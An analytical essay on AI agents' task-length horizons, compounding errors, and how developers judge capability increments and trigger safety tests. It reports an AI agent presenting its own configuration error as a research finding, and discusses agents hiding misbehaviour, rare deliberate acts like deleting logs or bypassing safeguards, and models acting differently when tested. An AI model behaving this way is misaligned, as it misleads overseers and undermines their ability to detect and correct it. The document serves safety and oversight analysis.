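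A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. The research group Epoch AI lists scores of 49% for GPT-4o and 87% for xAI's Grok 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. From these scores, the formula predicts that the horizon would grow 5.1 times, or 6.0 times after allowing for a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. The horizon on METR's older suite actually grew almost 12 times, from 9.2 minutes to 109 minutes. Answering science questions and writing software involve different steps, so the two were unlikely to improve at exactly the same rate.

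Forecasters can predict horizons well from benchmark scores if they fit the relationship to past models instead of deriving it from p^n. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) combined benchmark results into one capability score and compared it with METR's horizons. Among 14 reasoning models, the score accounted for about 98% of the variation. Donahue predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos, which is where METR's warning begins, so METR's task suite could hardly test the prediction. The close fit is also weak evidence that per-step errors connect scores to horizons, because both have risen steadily with each generation, and two quantities that rise together will fit each other well whatever the cause.

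### Where the gains came from

METR recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed at 5 hours 20 minutes, Opus 4.6's would be about 1.3 times as long, rather than 2.2 times.

Most of the difference came from a few machine learning research tasks. The table shows the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete.

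| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Running a model on programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| Local research question | 0% | 0% |

If errors are independent, raising success from 25% to 86% requires cutting the error rate about ninefold. That is far more than the overall growth in horizon suggests, and nothing changed on the last task. A general fall in per-step errors would have produced a more even pattern, so the gain looks more like the removal of particular weaknesses. METR observes that the four research tasks involve optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is especially good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and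 METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them.

Fewer errors can shorten a model's measured 50% horizon. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, so the curve fitted to its results slopes gently. Because there are few long tasks to constrain the curve, the gentle slope overestimates the 50% horizon. A developer who eliminated careless mistakes on short tasks could therefore make an agent more useful but lower its position on the best-known chart.

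Noise in the human times also inflates the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks rated longest are likely to have overestimated times. METR estimates that 80% of its expert guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. One attempt to remove the noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers the size of the adjustment very uncertain.

The software around the model changed as well. When METR moved from its own testing system, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was therefore 1.3 times as long as o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times as long in Inspect. Some of this is chance variation between runs, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher in Vivaria. On the new suite,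 the two systems gave very similar horizons for the three models METR tried in both.

METR also chooses a scaffold for each new model and sets limits on tokens and time. It checks whether the model had enough tokens, and human reviewers examine runs that may have cheated. These steps make the horizons fairer measures of each model's ability. They also mean that the change in horizon from one model to the next reflects the difference between two complete agents, so better tools or a larger budget can add to the growth.

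Changes in training probably explain why growth has been uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can reward a model for correct ones. It found no such acceleration on a test that models take without external tools, though the data were limited. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may reduce errors at each step, but it may also teach a model to test its work, keep going after a failure or recognise a familiar kind of problem, all of which would lengthen the horizon.

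### Tasks inside AI companies

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, so a company's own records are a useful comparison. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model includes data on internal use.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used both sets of data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do. According to Faisal, Naam put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long. Those in the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence, were 114 and 111 times as long.

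Naam estimated the larger numbers in these comparisons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. This kind of conversion turns small differences in the index into large differences in task length, and the index mixes skills that METR's suite does not weight equally. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra the highest overall score, 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led Astra by 167 to 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166 overall in *The Epoch Brief*.

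Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are plausible, based on a rough check using METR's November results. Suppose a leading model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and Opus 4.6's was about ten times. Ratios in that range would give the leading model an 80% horizon of roughly four to seven hours. That is 15 to 49 times as long as the real-task horizons of 9 to 16 minutes, a range that includes both of Naam's ratios.

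Another of Naam's comparisons is harder to defend. He puts the frontier's 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. If the 50% horizon was still only about 40 hours in November, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean that success fell much more steeply with task length than it did for either GPT-5 or Opus 4.6. The ratio of 133 also implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. With the adjusted figure of 16 minutes, the ratio would be 100.

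In an addendum to the essay, Naam answers three criticisms: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible. The comparison uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. METR found that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, but Naam complains that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

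Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose an agent's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, but some of the tasks employees give it are impossible whatever their length, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. If 10% are impossible, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon 2.3 times shorter. If 15% are impossible, the horizon is 5.5 times shorter. At 19%, the agent has to succeed on almost 99% of the possible tasks, and its horizon is about 40 times shorter, close to the gap that Naam found for Google. At 20% or more, it has no 80% horizon. So the gap could be very large even if the agent were equally reliable at each step in both settings.

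The growth rate is a more serious problem for the argument. If falling per-step errors were the main cause of longer horizons, horizons on real tasks and benchmark tasks should grow by similar factors. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. A fixed share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain this, since the same improvement would still multiply the horizon on the rest.

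Training may have improved the kinds of steps found in benchmarks more than those in real work. Employees may also have given the agents harder jobs as the agents improved, much as firms in Kremer's model match longer processes to more skilled workers. That shift could appear in a company's records but not in METR's suite, where the tasks are fixed. Four months of data from one company can't separate these explanations.

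### Working alongside people and meeting an employer's standard

In METR's small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence that the model caused the improvement. But participants could notice and repair the model's errors, so we can't infer how much longer a task Fable 5 could finish alone, and the results from this one task may not apply to other work.

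Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. In October, the best of the six models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every one of their results would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, which included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard.

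Meeting 65% of requirements can be much further from acceptable work than it sounds. If a job had ten independent requirements and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To have a 50% chance of meeting all ten, it would need a 93% chance of meeting each one. Hong and colleagues add that models may be meeting the easier requirements first, so the remaining 35% could take more than a proportional share of the effort.

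One of the failures also shows why a low error rate might not be enough. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities, when they were evidence that it had got a single setting wrong. An agent that was better at recovering from its errors would have saved the work, even if it had made the same initial mistake.

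Epoch's staff now partly automate at least one job from the test, making a basic chart. Epoch removed that task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The argument implies this sort of change for a user with a fixed standard. Removing a task once models can do it also lowers the average score on the remaining tasks, which makes later averages harder to compare with earlier ones.

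### What could produce the same record

The growth in time horizons is consistent with compounding, but it doesn't establish compounding as the cause. If steps were independent, any one of three changes would produce the 2.2-fold growth from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6: a fall in the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.45%, a rise in the recovery rate from 80% to 91% with no change in accuracy, or a way of working that needed fewer than half as many steps, each as reliable as before. Learning to do a few kinds of long task that the older model always failed could have the same effect on METR's curve. Zhao shows that the curve alone isn't enough to tell whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run successive models on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and token budget, and record which steps went wrong and which errors the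 agents repaired.

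## What compounding implies for calling an increment small

Before training a more capable model, a developer has to judge whether the increment is small enough for people to survive what goes wrong and learn from it. It has to do this even if researchers haven't yet worked out why task lengths have grown. Yudkowsky argues that this learning has a limit, because every earlier test will have been on a system too weak to kill or disempower everyone, and the first try on a system that is strong enough has to succeed.

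People who favour small increments can accept that there will be a first critical try and still expect developers to be prepared for it. If the previous model was almost as capable and behaved well in thousands of tests, the critical model differs only slightly from a system people already understand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on similar reasoning when it claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, undetected misalignment (the pursuit of goals the developers did not intend) unlikely in the models it covers. It also lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

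The dispute is therefore about how much we can learn about the next model by testing the current one. Calling an increment small is useful for this purpose only if models that are close together on the chosen scale also behave similarly.

### Why smaller increments aren't safer by themselves

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an economic model of slower AI development to separate two dangers, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. The danger of an increment comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard without changing the total danger of the increments.

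Dividing an advance into smaller increments doesn't reduce that total either. Gan's scenario uses a 75% chance of catastrophe over a full-speed advance, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Suppose all of this danger comes from increments. Each increment carries a risk of 13% if developers make the advance in ten equal increments and 1.4% if they make it in a hundred, but the total is 75% in both cases.

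The total risk falls only if people learn something between increments. If they learn enough from testing each model to cut the danger of the next increment by 20%, the total risk is 46% when the advance is split into ten increments and less than 7% when it is split into a hundred. But people would probably learn less from a hundredth of the advance than from a tenth of it. Learning also takes time. In Gan's scenario, a developer that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the hazard, and Gan points out that nobody has measured the real rate.

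Gan's basic model also assumes that what researchers learn now will keep protecting people from later, stronger models. Yudkowsky doubts this, and if he is right, a hundred careful increments could be about as dangerous as a single large one.

### Four points or 2.4 doublings

Gan measures capability on an index from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that dominates top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Developers have no such index, and the same increment can look tiny or enormous depending on which of their existing scales they use. The table shows a rise in per-step reliability from 95% to 99%.

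| Scale | Older model | Newer model | Size of the increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step reliability | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Errors per 1,000 steps | 50 | 10 | a fivefold cut |
| Nines of reliability | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 of a nine |
| 50% horizon | 13.5 steps | 69 steps | 2.4 doublings |
| Success on a 5-step job | 77% | 95% | 18 points |
| Success on a 50-step job | 8% | 61% | 53 points |
| Success on a 500-step job | 1 in 140 billion | 1 in 150 | less than 1 point |

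Someone who tested both models only on 500-step jobs would probably see nothing but failures and conclude that little had changed, but would see a large improvement on 50-step jobs.

Task length is a better scale than percentage points for judging how much the older model's tests reveal about the newer one. Suppose an agent gains access to a company's payroll system at step 80 of a job, and any error before then ends the run. The older model gets that far in 1.7% of runs and the newer one in 45%. In a hundred runs of the older model, testers would see it with payroll access about twice, so they would know very little about a situation that the newer model reaches almost half the time.

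The same is true of late stages in general. If both models work on a very long job until their first error, 8% of the older model's correct steps come after the fiftieth step, compared with 61% of the newer model's. With runs five times as long, the newer model does most of its work at stages the older model seldom reached.

Testers can partly fix this by starting the older model at step 80 with a prepared record of the first 79 steps. This avoids many failed runs, but the record has to resemble one the agent would have produced, and a model that detects something artificial may behave differently.

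Even task length doesn't measure everything that matters about an increment. A model could gain a new ability, such as recognising when it is being tested, while the length of the tasks it can complete hardly changes. And an increment of a tenth of a doubling in task length is large for anyone with a dangerous use that the older model couldn't quite manage. A developer needs to know both how much the model has changed and what the change makes possible before calling an increment small.

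### Forecasting length and forecasting uses

One objection to this alarm is that developers can prepare for large effects if they are predictable, and progress looks smooth on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who follows task length won't be surprised by 2.4 doublings, which would take less than nine months at the recent pace. Fogelson and colleagues cite work in which a single capability scale, fitted to many benchmarks, rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute.

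However, a forecast of task length doesn't show which uses will become possible. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

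In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them today.

The rate of improvement can also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) says that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. From there, reaching 0.70 would take about 17 months at the old rate and two and a half at the new one. The acceleration is uncertain, however. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact,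 and that OpenAI acknowledges having used only a small amount of data to measure the loss.

### Warnings from repeated runs

Another objection is that occasional successes give advance warning. An agent with an 8% success rate on a 50-step job will probably fail on any one attempt, but it has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. Testers who run the older model 30 times would probably learn that it could sometimes do the job before a newer model could do it reliably.

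This works well for a job at the edge of the older model's ability. For longer jobs, the number of runs rises very quickly.

| Steps in the job | Older model's success rate | Newer model's success rate | Runs of the older model for a 95% chance of seeing a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7% | 61% | 38 |
| 100 | 0.59% | 37% | 505 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 13% | about 85,000 |

A tester limited to 30 runs would have a 16% chance of seeing the older model finish the 100-step job even once. The newer model finishes it more than a third of the time.

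Testers can get more warning by dividing a dangerous job into stages and testing each one separately. An agent that completes each of five stages 60% of the time completes the whole job about 8% of the time, but a handful of runs on each stage would show that it can do every part. The testers would still have to assume that the agent does as well when it continues from its own earlier work as when it starts each stage from a clean record.

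Repeating a test more times doesn't help when failures are systematic. An agent that always fails at one essential operation will fail the task every time, and its successor may succeed every time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the chat-model training task that Opus 4.5 never completed. Testing the stages separately would help in this case too, because it would show that a single operation was holding the older model back. Testers could then check that operation in the next model.

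### Unreliability as protection

Harmful projects can be long too. If stealing money or sabotaging a company takes 1,000 correct actions, an agent with 99% per-step reliability succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Compounding errors then protect people from the agent, though they also make it useless for long honest work.

When an agent becomes reliable enough to complete a dangerous task, people lose both the protection its unreliability gave them and the failed attempts that could have alerted them to the danger. On a 1,000-step task, an agent with 99% per-step reliability fails about 23,000 times on average before its first success. Raising its reliability by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, reduces that average to fewer than two failures, which removes almost all of the warnings. At 99.99%, the agent usually succeeds on its first attempt.

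Secrecy might make the protection last a little longer. An agent doing honest work can make a mistake, read the error message and try again, but an agent that is hiding something may be caught by its first mistake. Suppose an agent has 99% per-step reliability and repairs 80% of its errors in open work, but any error in secret work exposes it. Its 50% horizon is 346 steps for open work and 69 for secret work, so tests of ordinary jobs would overstate what it could do in secret. But the difference is only about 2.3 doublings of the horizon, so a few more increments would let it do in secret what it can now do openly.

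An agent's unreliability gives much less protection against an attacker who loses little when an attempt fails. Someone who can launch 10,000 independent attempts with the 99% agent has a 35% chance that at least one completes all 1,000 actions. Defenders would need to act on the early failures, before a later attempt succeeds.

### The cost of testing every increment

A plan that relies on testing each model requires time and money for the tests. Confirming an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without an error, or about 4,700 with one error. If each trial is a job that takes the agent an hour, running 3,000 of them one after another takes about four months. Running them in parallel is faster but costs about the same.

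If developers divide an advance into ten increments, they have to pay for testing ten times. They could save money by assuming that most of the old model's results still hold for the new one, but the tests are supposed to check that assumption.

Small increments are also harder to detect than large ones. Testers need about 4,700 steps from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 148,000 to detect a fall from 1% to 0.9%. Seven successive cuts of one tenth slightly more than halve the error rate. A developer that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, using a few thousand steps, could therefore halve its error rate without any single comparison showing a clear change. Comparing every new model with the same older one avoids this problem.

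### Rare bad acts

Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to do something harmful. Suppose an agent deliberately does something its user would forbid, such as deleting a log or bypassing a safeguard, in one of every 10,000 actions. The chance of at least one such act is about 1% over 100 actions and about 63% over 10,000.

A gain in reliability can therefore make a task more likely to include a bad act, even if the agent's tendency to commit one doesn't change. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 6,900. If users then give the agent tasks of that length, the chance that a full-length task includes at least one bad act rises from 0.7% to 50%.

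A given amount of work contains about the same number of bad acts whether it is split into 100 tasks of 69 actions or done as one task of 6,900. But in the long task, the agent gets further before anyone looks. A person who reviews each short task can stop the agent after the first one with a bad act, while a person who reviews only the long task may find that thousands of later actions depend on the bad act. Monitoring software can restore much of the protection lost in longer tasks. If it blocks 99% of bad acts, the chance that at least one gets through in 10,000 actions falls back to 1%.

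Testers would need to observe about 30,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing one act this rare. That is feasible if the acts occur at random, because 300 runs of 100 actions would be enough. But if an agent misbehaves only late in long jobs, testers will never see it in short runs, and an agent that can recognise a test may not misbehave during one at all. Anthropic's Risk Report lists among its limitations the possibilities that models are more aware of testing than Anthropic believes and that misalignment takes forms that are harder to find.

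The chance of at least one bad act matters most when a single act can do irreversible damage. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about populations of AI models. People should worry about the worst system anyone can use if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but the average matters more if many well-behaved systems can defend against a few bad ones.

### What prompts new safety tests

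Suppose a developer trains a model that does the same kinds of tasks as its predecessor but makes a fifth as many errors. Whether anyone would reassess its risks depends on what the developer's policy measures.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. At the recent pace, task length would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This comparison prevents a series of small increments from going unnoticed. But the policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically, so the company could reasonably decide that a gain of four points does or doesn't qualify.

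Anthropic promises an analysis of any internal-only model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Its Risk Reports must also cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The second rule is more likely to apply when a model becomes more reliable, because it depends on how people use the model, but it takes effect only after the company has begun to trust the model with that work.

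The policy's most quantitative threshold concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic considers it crossed if AI capabilities improve, or seem likely to improve, at twice the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. A single jump in reliability would count only to the extent that it raised this overall rate.

Applying the threshold has still required judgement. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that, in early November, METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that their catastrophic risks were low. Outsiders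 can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expected models and overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that this model had not met it. Both statements can be true. A developer that counts only what it observes in finished models will always learn about an increment after making it, so including expected models is a sensible response to compounding.

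A developer may be reluctant to make such a declaration if the consequences are burdensome. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as one justification for replacing the company's earlier policy. Under the old rules, crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive protections or even pause, so it had a reason not to declare one crossed. The same pressure could influence how a developer applies a vague phrase such as "significantly more capable".

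Pachocki's proposal would rely less on each company's judgement. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

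The most relevant drawback of pretraining loss here is that it doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were 127, 142.5 and 149. On METR's older suite, o3's time horizon was about ten times as long as GPT-4o's. A limit based only on loss would have treated these three models as nearly identical. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before any of them because its loss was lower, at 0.876, even though it scored only 137 on the index.

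A fivefold cut in errors would therefore count towards a loss limit if it came from better pretraining, but not if it came from reinforcement learning. The other two drawbacks Kaplan raised, according to 机器之心, are that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that a limit might lead them to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be more dangerous.

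Compute thresholds have a similar gap, because a developer can improve reliability through better methods without crossing them. 机器之心 reports that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

Limits can also lead to a large increment later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a perplexity limit but warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms under it. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or the company broke it.

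The public may face a milder version of this problem. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). By then its strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, and its strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Staff had also used internal models that scored 175.8 in August and 181.8 in September. If Anthropic releases its strongest internal model, the increment will be larger for the public than for the staff who worked with the models in between.

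Kaplan proposes that developers keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index taken after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how often humans take part. The index would reflect gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't. But if it relied on short benchmarks that models had nearly solved, it might barely change when the error rate fell from 1% to 0.2%.

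Measures of actual use would show the effects of such a gain more clearly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates compute. But these figures would change only after staff started delegating more work. Kaplan also supports a pause of some days between training a new internal model and using it for capability research, which would give evaluators time to examine the model first.

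A developer could tie fresh tests to task length, for instance by requiring them whenever the 50% or 80% horizon doubled. This rule would trigger tests after a gain in reliability alone, whether the gain came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a better scaffold. It would be hard to apply precisely because the uncertainty in METR's horizon estimates is about as large as one doubling. Testing the old and new models on the same tasks would help, but the developer would still need enough long tasks to tell one doubling from two.
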